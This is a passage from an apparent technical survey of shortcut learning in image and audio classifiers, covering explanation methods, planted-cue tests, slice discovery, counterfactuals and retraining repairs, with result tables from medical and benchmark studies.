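| Model | Original index | After Waiv's fine-tuning | After SPECTRA |
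|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA's scores may be slightly inflated, because its developers used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep. Most models end up scoring near 0.9 with either method, so the hospital still influences which patches look alike. Some models improve much less. For example, Waiv's method raised the original Phikon's score only from 0.48 to 0.63.

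How much these signatures matter depends on the task. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* tested ten models on hospitals and scanners that were missing from their classifiers' training data. Performance stayed high for detecting whether a slide contained a tumour, but fell clearly for sorting patches into several tissue types. This drop did not show up in tests that mixed patches from all sources. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that some models were encouragingly robust for soft-tissue tumours, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

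### Diagnoses from silence

Researchers also hope to detect illnesses from a person's voice. One way to check such a system is to remove the voice and see whether it still works. A study of the Pitt corpus, a set of recordings used for detecting Alzheimer's disease, reported almost 100% accuracy using only the silent parts.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, ran this test on five other datasets. They used software to remove the speech, joined the remaining pieces and trained a classifier on them. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores when it used features from a pretrained speech model. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1.

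| Dataset | Classifier's task | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired speech) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so the classifier had to identify where each recording took place. Its score of 0.89 shows that silence can contain clear evidence of the room or the equipment.

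The evidence about diagnoses is weaker. TORGO has only 15 speakers, with about a fifth in the test set, so its scores depend on roughly three people. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of the 275 participants were not depressed, so a rule that calls everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.66. A score of 0.74, with or without speech, is not far above that. The original MDVR-KCL recordings don't show the effect, since silence scored much worse than full audio with all three feature sets that Jouaiti and Ma tried. After they filtered out background noise, however, silence scored 0.87 with one feature set, while full audio scored 0.73.

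Jouaiti and Ma also applied feature attribution to TORGO, and the method ranked loudness as the most important cue. Loudness can reflect a person's illness, but also their distance from the microphone. When the researchers made all the recordings equally loud, the classifier still scored 0.83, using variations in the sound of the voice instead. So loudness was not essential to its performance, even though it ranked first.

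## Can explanation methods reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

Most of the tests that exposed shortcuts in medical AI began with a suspicion. Researchers matched patients by scanner, or removed the speech from recordings, because they already thought the scanner or the room might matter. When nobody suspects a shortcut, post hoc explanations might help a developer notice that a network relied on something odd. This sometimes happens, as when researchers found that a deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding around the edge of the picture. But in a controlled study, people who didn't know what to look for failed to clearly reject faulty models, whichever type of explanation they had.

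### Scoring each pixel

Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input mattered to one output. The simplest version uses the gradient. If F(x) is a network's score for "cow" on image x, the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ measures how quickly that score changes as pixel i changes. A saliency map shows the size of this value at each pixel.

Gradients can miss a cue that has already had its full effect. Suppose the score depends on the amount of grass, g, and on how cow-like the shape is, s:

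F = min(1, 2g + 0.5s)

When g and s are both 1, the sum is 2.5 and the score stays at its maximum of 1. A small change in either cue does not change the score, so both gradients are zero.

Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoids this problem. It starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along a straight path to the real image:

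IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the sum at a fraction α of the way along the path is 2.5α, so the score stops rising at α = 0.4. Grass gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and shape gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. These add up to 1, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. This property is called completeness. But the result depends on the baseline. A pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero, so a black mark in the corner of an X-ray would get no credit if the baseline were a black image.

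Some methods produce clearer pictures by changing the calculation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the image. Guided Backprop discards negative values as it works backwards through the layers. One sanity check for such methods replaces the weights in a network's later layers with random numbers. This ruins the network's answers, so a map that explains those answers should change too. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies, including *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), that found that maps from methods like Guided Backprop do not depend on the later layers. Such a map can look convincing and still reveal little about why the network gave its answer.

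### Testing a concept

A saliency map can highlight a patch of grass without showing whether its colour or its texture mattered. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, instead tests a concept that a person chooses. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as grass, and a set of random images.
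2. Run both sets through the network and record one layer's activity, h.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept.
4. For each image of a class, calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to h, and take its inner product with v. A positive result means that moving the activity slightly towards the concept would raise the score.
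5. Report the share of images with a positive result.

The first three steps build a probe, and the fourth tests whether the output responds to what the probe detects. On its own, a probe for grass could not distinguish the imaginary network that used only shape from the one that used only grass. If v points purely in the direction for grass, TCAV gives zero for the shape network and a positive result for the grass network.

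This works less well if the concept images also differ from the random ones in some other way. If most of the grass pictures contain cows, v will point partly towards cow shape, and TCAV may wrongly indicate that the first network uses grass.

### Ranking the training examples

Influence functions trace an answer back to the training data. They estimate how the loss on a test image xₜ would change if a training image xᵢ had counted slightly more. Retraining the network for every training image would take far too long, so the method uses an approximation:

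I(xₜ, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

The gradients are with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Roughly, a training image has a large influence if adjusting the weights to fit it would also strongly change the loss on the test image. If the most influential images for a test image of a cow on grass all show grass, a developer might suspect that the network relies on the background.

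These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. Adebayo and colleagues therefore trained a simpler linear model to imitate each network and ranked the training images for the linear model instead. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the original network's.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used another attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It passes the output score back through the layers, dividing each unit's share, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, those inputs get relevances of 6 and 2.

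The researchers compared a deep network with an older kind of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, using the 9,963 photographs in PASCAL VOC. Both were good at recognising horses. For some pictures, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply and the deep network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

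Heatmaps also helped the researchers find an odd strategy in a deep network that played the Atari game Pinball. The maps highlighted high-scoring switches but not the flippers. The researchers then watched the game and saw the network nudging the table to roll the ball back and forth over a switch indefinitely.

People can't study thousands of heatmaps one at a time, so the team developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

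1. Make a heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, which treats the maps as points joined by links and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues from that calculation to judge how many well-separated groups there are. A large jump between one eigenvalue and the next suggests a clear division.
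5. Show examples from each group to a person.

SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures. One group highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that the deep network used for aeroplanes. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the edges of the pictures. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. When the researchers changed the type of padding, the network's output changed markedly. They had missed this shortcut earlier, when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

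This is good evidence that explanations can reveal an unsuspected shortcut. However, both the tag and the padding were easy to see and appeared in similar places in many images. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so it should be worse at isolating a cue that moves around or covers the whole image. We also can't tell from a few successes how many shortcuts it misses.

### A test with planted cues

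Adebayo and colleagues measured how well explanations work by planting their own shortcuts. They used hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, a striped pattern, or a blurred background.

They then checked that each faulty model used the cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model had not assigned to the target class, added the cue, and measured the share that the model now assigned to that class. They labeled a model "spurious" if this share was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

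For feature attribution, the researchers used a standard measure of how similar two images look. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made three main comparisons:

- Known cue: how closely does the faulty model's map of a tagged image match an ideal map that highlights only the tag? A high score is good.
- Unknown cue: how similar are the faulty and normal models' maps of images without the tag? A high score is bad, because the maps give a developer no reason for concern.
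- False alarm: how similar are the two models' maps of tagged images? A high score is bad, because the normal model then appears to use the tag too.

The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the three datasets when the cue was the tag.

| Method | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.51–0.71 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.46–0.59 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49–0.76 | 0.33–0.41 | 0.47–0.64 |
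| Integrated gradients | 0.47–0.79 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.45–0.68 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.76–0.88 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.68–0.73 |

Guided Backprop was the best at highlighting a known tag, but its maps also changed least between faulty and normal models, as expected from the sanity checks. All four methods tended to highlight the tag even in models that ignored it. For tagged images, their maps from normal models scored 0.41 to 0.81 in similarity to the ideal map of the tag. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore still needs to remove it and check whether the model's answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

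Blur was much harder to detect. Even when the researchers knew about it, the maps' similarity to the ideal was only 0.13 to 0.35.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it did poorly on blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than feature attribution. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal models. An automatic variant called ACE uses segments of images as possible concepts, so nobody has to name them. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

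Influence ranking had a similar limitation. For a test image with the cue, a faulty model's most influential training images often had the cue too. But a developer would have to choose such a test image and notice what the training images had in common. A common quality measure is the share of influential images from the same class as the test image. This measure improved in faulty models, so it could falsely reassure a developer.

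### How much rests on the user study

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods are ineffective when the cue is unknown, but their similarity scores clearly support this for only one of the four attribution methods, Guided Backprop. For the other three, the unknown-cue scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42, mostly weak similarity on the paper's own scale. So the faulty models' maps looked different from the normal models' maps, even on images without the tag.

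But a difference isn't necessarily a useful warning, because a developer usually has one model and no normal version to compare it with. Two normal models with different random seeds might also produce different maps. The explanations are useful if people can recognise a fault from them, so the argument depends largely on the user study.

The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

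| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: faulty model | Told: normal model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who used TCAV and knew about the possible cues rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. Among those who didn't know about the cues, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The explanations seem to have made these people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. One-point differences also deserve some caution, since people who knew about the cues but saw no explanation rated the faulty model above the normal one.

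The study is reasonable evidence that people with mixed experience can't rely on these explanations to find an unknown shortcut, but weaker evidence about a specialist with weeks to investigate. It also doesn't contradict SpRAy's success, because SpRAy grouped heatmaps from a whole dataset that contained the cue, while the study's unknown-cue scores cover only images without it. If a cue is common in the training data, a test set from the same source will usually contain it too.

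### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information about a shortcut that people fail to notice. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that predicted from an explanation whether the model was faulty. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the rest, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

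The cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. The table gives the range of the classifier's accuracy across the three cues on two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes.

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept extraction | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate with heatmaps of images that did not contain the cue and came from unrelated classes. People could see nothing unusual in these heatmaps.

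Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, where a perfect heatmap scored 1. The classifier that Cardozo and colleagues used instead was right only 51% of the time with the noise, as it should have been.

The results show that explanations can contain useful evidence about a shortcut. But they don't show how to find an unknown one, because the classifier learned from dozens of networks that the researchers had deliberately trained to use the same cue. A more convincing test would be to train the classifier on squares and stripes, then check whether it detects a different kind of cue. The images were also far simpler than photographs or X-rays.

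### Comparing heatmaps from three networks

Newer methods need less human judgement, but many still need someone to name a possible cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, which tests whether a network uses image regions that reveal a particular attribute, such as a patient's sex. OSCAR compares the network with one trained on the same task using data in which the attribute is balanced, and with another trained to predict the attribute itself.

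OSCAR divides each network's heatmaps into regions, ranks the regions by importance in every image, and takes each region's median rank across images. It then uses linear regression to remove the part of the other two rankings that the balanced network's ranking predicts, and correlates what is left. A high correlation means the tested network differs from the balanced one by giving more importance to the regions that reveal the attribute.

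In the main experiments, the researchers trained networks on data with a strong spurious correlation between sex and the label. OSCAR's correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for hair colour in CelebA, 0.76 to 0.92 for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. As the researchers added training images that broke the spurious correlation, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose and OSCAR's correlation fell. A probe could not distinguish networks trained on biased data from those trained on balanced data. On CelebA, it predicted sex from a ResNet-50's features with an AUC of 0.982 after biased training and 0.972 after balanced training.

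The researchers also used the maps to reduce the influence of suspect regions when the network made predictions. On CelebA, this raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while maps with their values moved to the wrong places left it at 21.1% on average. On chest X-rays, the same method raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% and slightly lowered another's. The cue for sex may be too spread out in X-rays for the method to work well.

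OSCAR can help when people can't see the cue, because nobody has to mark where sex appears in a brain scan. But someone has to suspect that the model is using sex as a shortcut, and have a sex label for each patient. The images also need to line up, so that the same region shows roughly the same thing in each one.

An average map can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a separate map for each image and groups the maps into recurring patterns, much as SpRAy does. In one CelebA group, the network was wrong on nine of the ten most typical images, and nine of the ten showed men. A reviewer can use such groups to find images worth checking. The method still tests one known attribute at a time, and the researchers suggest first using other tools to propose candidate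 attributes.

### Screening many concepts at once

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses the false alarms that arise when concepts are correlated. If a network uses a patient's sex and income is correlated with sex, a probe for income may succeed even though the network doesn't use income. ICON analyzes all the concepts and the correct answer together, and divides up the variation in a layer's activity. It first finds combinations of concepts that vary with the activity. Within each combination, it credits the strongest concept first and gives each weaker one only what it adds. It also reports the share of the variation that none of them explains.

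The researchers tested this on pictures of skin lesions by adding an image of a microscope lens to some of the melanomas. One network was trained without the lens, so it could not have learned to use the lens as a shortcut. As the lens became more strongly correlated with melanoma in the test images, a probe's score for the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts. ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers. In networks trained on pictures with the lens, ICON's score in the output rose to 43% as the spurious correlation became stronger.

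They also examined a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They supplied 30 concepts, and ICON identified sex as the main one in the network's output. When they retrained the network on a smaller sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller sample may account for part of the drop, but the result supports ICON's explanation.

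This is closer to finding an unsuspected shortcut, since nobody has to single out sex in advance, though it must be on the list and someone must have recorded it. The unexplained share can hint that something is missing. For a network that estimated a person's age from a brain scan, the 30 concepts and the person's true age left about 22% of the variation in the output unexplained. The unexplained part could come from an unlisted cue or from a listed one that the network represents nonlinearly, and ICON can't distinguish between them.

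Crediting the strongest concept first reduces false alarms, but it could hide a real shortcut that is closely correlated with a stronger concept or with the correct answer. Rane and colleagues recommend using a separate test to confirm any concept that ICON identifies.

### Methods that propose the cue

A few recent methods try to generate the list of possible cues automatically. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for suspicious directions in a trained network's activity without any labels for the cue. Suppressing those directions substantially improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. The results are encouraging, but researchers already knew the shortcuts in both datasets.

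*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the links between internal features in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. It looks for features that the model uses to recognize a class but that would rarely appear with that class in unbiased surroundings. It gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. The method works without human annotation, but it still needs some way to judge which surroundings are unbiased.

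*S²COPE* (2026) produces concepts in words. From 29,967 pictures of skin lesions, it generated descriptions such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without being given the information that coloured patches often appear beside harmless lesions. However, the researchers used labels for the patches to choose which of these concepts to use for filtering the training images. They then retrained a classifier on the filtered images. Adding a patch to a picture of a malignant lesion that the classifier had got right caused an error 74.9% of the time before retraining and 59.9% afterwards.

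## How else can shortcuts be found, confirmed and removed?

Heatmaps and concept tests start from what happens inside a network. An auditor can also choose or alter the inputs and see how the network's answers change. This is fairly simple if the auditor already suspects a cue, but otherwise they have to search for candidates first.

### Testing a suspected cue

One way to test whether a network uses grass to recognise cows is to collect equal numbers of photographs from each group, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and measure its accuracy on the group where it does worst (worst-group accuracy). Testing it on photographs from a new place is not a substitute, because the same shortcut may work there too, as DeGrave and colleagues warned.

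Balanced groups have two weaknesses. First, photographs that break the correlation are scarce, so the groups are often small and the accuracy estimates are imprecise. If the network is right about 20 of 25 cows on sand, its true accuracy on such pictures could plausibly be from 61 to 91%. Second, cows on beaches may differ from cows in pastures in other ways, such as the light or the distance from the camera, so a low score doesn't prove that the sand caused the errors.

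The other test changes only the suspected cue, such as the background of a photograph. The flip rate is the share of images for which this change alters the network's answer. Swapping grass and sand flips every answer the background rule gives and none of the shape rule's, even though the shape rule gets 8% of the animals wrong. The flip rate measures reliance on a cue, not accuracy, so an auditor needs to measure both.

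Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2022) tested a skin cancer classifier for a learned shortcut in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. In its training photographs, coloured patches appeared only beside harmless lesions. When the researchers inserted a patch next to a malignant lesion, the classifier's answer could change to "benign". They also removed the patches from the training images with inpainting, which fills in part of an image to match its surroundings. A classifier trained on the cleaned images relied less on patches.

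Some cues are harder to cut and paste, so Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, used a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images, to add or remove a cue such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. To check the approach, they trained classifiers on three datasets in which the cue correlated with the label to different degrees. If adding or removing the cue changes a classifier's confidence more when that correlation was stronger in training, the test is detecting the shortcut. Confidence is also a more sensitive measure than how often the answer changes, since a cue can influence an answer without reversing it.

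### Searching for groups of errors

An auditor with no suspect can start from the network's mistakes. Slice discovery looks for groups of inputs that have something in common and on which the model does unusually badly. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which a group S is an error slice if

(average error in S) − (average error overall) > τ

for some chosen threshold τ. On the original cow and camel photographs, the background rule's error is 5% overall and 100% for cows on sand, a gap of 95 points. The difficulty is to find that group when nobody has labelled the sand.

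Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, do this in three steps:

1. Embed: convert each image into a list of numbers, using a model trained on images with captions. Similar images get similar numbers, and so does text that describes them.
2. Slice: group images that have similar numbers, the same correct label and the same answer from the classifier. One group might be cows that the classifier calls camels.
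3. Describe: find the phrase whose numbers best match the group, such as "a cow on a beach".

Researchers tested Domino on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice it should find. Although each slice matched a category that people had already named, Domino found only 36% of them. Earlier methods found no more than 23%. Domino produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings.

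A high error rate on a slice is also not necessarily caused by a shortcut. The test settings included slices that were rare in training, slices with wrong labels, and slices that broke a spurious correlation. A network may do badly on photographs taken at night because it has seen few of them. Slice discovery can't find a shortcut that causes no errors in the test set. If every cow in the test set stands on grass, the background rule causes no mistakes on cows, so there are no errors to group.

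Searching through many groups also turns up some that have high error rates by chance. Suppose a model makes random errors on 10% of images, and a program examines 1,000 groups of 20 images each. About 11 of them will have an error rate of 30% or more by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which audits language models, treats groups found by such a search only as candidates. It adds that finding a combination of several properties isn't separate evidence that each one explains the errors. *GH-ESD* uses a stricter criterion, requiring errors to rise consistently as inputs fit the proposed description more closely. For example, if sand is the problem, the model should make more mistakes on pictures with more sand.

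The description can be wrong even when the group is real. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that the words usually come from a separate model with no connection to the classifier's calculations. Their method uses networks that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then base the label on those concepts alone. It switches each concept on and off, measures how much the output changes, and groups the mistakes by the concepts that change it most. The description is then based on what the model computes, but the method doesn't work on ordinary networks and can't name a concept that is missing from the network's list.

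### Asking what would change the answer

A counterfactual image is a slightly altered version of an image that gets a different answer from the classifier. Here nobody chooses the cue in advance. A program searches for an image x′ that makes

ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ‖x′ − x‖

as small as possible, where y′ is the new answer it wants and λ sets the penalty for straying from the original. If the easiest way to turn "camel" into "cow" is to colour the sand green, the network probably relies on the background.

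The search must also keep the image realistic, or it will tend to produce an adversarial example. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes SCE, a program that uses a diffusion model to keep the image realistic. SCE follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which helps it avoid meaningless changes. It tries to alter one feature at a time, then blocks that feature so the next counterfactual has to change something else.

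The counterfactuals for a classifier meant to detect blond hair at first added or removed make-up. Those for a classifier that sorted ovarian follicles by growth stage changed the follicle's size instead of its cell layers. A person can recognise these changes as wrong without having suspected make-up or size beforehand, but needs to know what the right change would look like.

### Comparing models that learn differently

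Shortcut hull learning examines a dataset rather than a particular network. *Mitigating data bias and ensuring reliable evaluation of AI models* introduces it to avoid testing cues one by one, which soon becomes impossible because the number of possible cues grows exponentially with input size. The method trains a varied set of models that tend to learn different kinds of pattern, then looks for the features they all share.

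Suppose one model learns to tell cows from camels by background and another by outline. The two models share no features, so a model can solve the task on this dataset without using the outline. If the dataset had no shortcuts, every successful model would have to use the outline, even if other features were easier to learn.

The researchers used the method to develop a shortcut-free dataset about topology (properties such as whether a figure is all in one piece), and tested how well networks handle such global properties. The method suits benchmark designers. It is less useful to a hospital that wants to check one network, because it finds shortcuts that the data make possible without showing whether that network uses them. It could also miss a shortcut that none of the chosen models learns.

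### Shortcuts in sound recordings

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes combined explanations with written descriptions in a study of sound classifiers from September 2026, *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. Their method works as follows:

1. Silence or mask short pieces of a recording, and see which pieces matter most to the classifier's answer.
2. Keep the most important tenth of the recording and silence the rest.
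3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. Have another language model pick out up to five concepts that recur across 30 recordings of a class and are absent from other classes.
5. Keep a concept if at least three of the six audio models led to it.

To test the method, the researchers needed classifiers with known shortcuts, so they chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings. They trained two classifiers for each pair. For applause and laughter, for example, they trained one on applause that always came with laughter and the other on applause without laughter. They counted a shortcut as learned if the first classifier did significantly better on test recordings with the extra sound than on those without it. In the table, guessing would score 0.5.

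| Class and planted cue | Score with cue | Score without cue | Concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None related to clocks |

The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts. The method identified three of them and described the fourth, wind, only vaguely as a "continuous sound", though someone could identify it by listening to the recordings. The method produced no false alarms about the planted cues. It did not report a clock for the dog classifier, or any of the planted cues for the five classifiers trained without them.

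The evidence that the bird classifier learned a shortcut is weaker than it looks in the table. The two test sets contain different bird recordings, and the ones with wind may be easier to classify. Even the classifier trained without wind scored 0.845 on them, compared with 0.762 on the others. That difference could account for nearly half of the apparent effect. For applause, the bias is in the opposite direction, since the classifier trained without laughter scored lower on recordings with laughter.

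### What planted cues can show

Researchers who plant a cue know what a detection method should find, so they can count its misses and false alarms. Some add a tag to images. Others, such as Bolaños and colleagues, select real examples so that two things coincide. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a similar design for chest X-rays. The researchers left out some patients to create an age difference of about ten years between people with and without a disease, and made a second dataset in which ages were roughly matched. They didn't alter any images, so the cue was as subtle as it would be in a clinic.

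A method that finds planted cues may still miss natural ones. Researchers usually plant one strong cue that has a name, while a real dataset may contain several weak cues that overlap. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that come from careless sampling, such as a photographer's signature on one class of picture, from those that exist in the world, such as water behind waterbirds. A pasted tag is more like the signature than the water. Failure on a planted cue is more informative than success, because if a method misses an obvious tag, we have little reason to trust it to find a fainter cue.

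The list of shortcuts that a method is scored against can also be incomplete. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, on tissue images where the hospital's colouring was the intended shortcut. SpRAy grouped some images by a black bar that, by chance, appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue. This counted as a failure to find the intended shortcut, but the network may have been using the bar.

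A sensible compromise is to test a detector on known cues and then apply it to real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* did this with classifiers that each looked for one kind of cue in COVID-19 X-rays. Differences in sharpness and contrast were enough to distinguish positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had compiled. This shows that COVIDx contains a spurious correlation, but a network trained on COVIDx might not use that correlation.

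### From a candidate to a cause

All these searches produce candidate shortcuts that still need to be tested. In the audio study, for example, "crowd noise" appeared among the concepts for applause even when the planted laughter was absent, and 21 of the 30 recordings had crowd-related tags. The researchers consider this a strength of the method because it can reveal shortcuts they had not planned. But crowds are present at most applause, so crowd noise could have been in the important pieces without affecting the classifier's answer. To find out, someone would have to remove the crowd noise, keep the applause, and see whether the answers changed.

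This kind of intervention also needs a control, because the editing itself can change the model's answers. Suppose pasting a coloured patch beside malignant lesions flips 40% of the answers, and pasting a plain grey square of the same size flips 10%. Then only about 30 percentage points are due to the coloured patch itself. The test is also best run on new images, because those that suggested the candidate shortcut may fit it by chance.

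A low flip rate doesn't prove that a network never relies on a cue. The grass might not affect the network's answer when the whole cow is visible but change it when the cow is half hidden. The test has to include the hard cases where the shortcut would matter.

### Removing the shortcut

Removing a suspected shortcut is a harder test of the diagnosis. If a network fails on cows on sand because it uses the background, making it stop using the background should improve its accuracy on those cows. If the diagnosis is wrong, the repair will target something harmless and the failures will remain. Continued failures are weaker evidence than an improvement, though, because a correct diagnosis can be followed by a bad repair.

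Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss as the goal of training. It looks for weights θ that

minimize max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in group g. The background rule does terribly by this standard, because its loss on cows on sand is so high. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight and raises it when the group's loss is high, so the network concentrates on whatever it is worst at. It also needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights, or early stopping, because a large network can otherwise memorise the few cows on sand.

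Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of examples from every group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the animal's shape and that the last layer just gives the background too much weight. That assumption held up well in Le and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment.

Both methods need to know which group each example belongs to. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, needs a teacher instead:

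1. Generate a counterfactual for each training image, so that the network changes its answer.
2. Ask the teacher, who may be a human expert or another model, whether the picture now really shows the other class.
3. If it doesn't, add the picture to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain the network, and repeat if necessary.

If the network classifies a camel as a cow once the sand is changed to green, the teacher answers that it is still a camel. The training set then gains a camel on a green background. CFKD can work even if the original data contain no such examples. The teacher's judgement is essential. When Bender and colleagues used a teacher that answered at random, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

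### Comparing the repairs

Delzer and Bender compared these methods under difficult conditions. They used five image collections: artificial squares, two sets of celebrity faces, tissue from breast cancer patients, and ovarian follicles. They made two versions of every collection except the follicles, which gave nine datasets. Eight of these had only 800 images for training and 200 for validation, the data used to choose between models. A rare group in these eight had eight training images and two validation images.

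They also tested two methods that find a direction for the cue in the network's activity, much as TCAV does. P-ClArC erases that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. The table gives accuracy averaged equally over the four groups in each version, then over versions. The last two columns cover the five versions for which SpRAy produced usable group labels.

| Method | All nine, true labels | Five, true labels | Same five, SpRAy labels |
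|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (uses no group labels) | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

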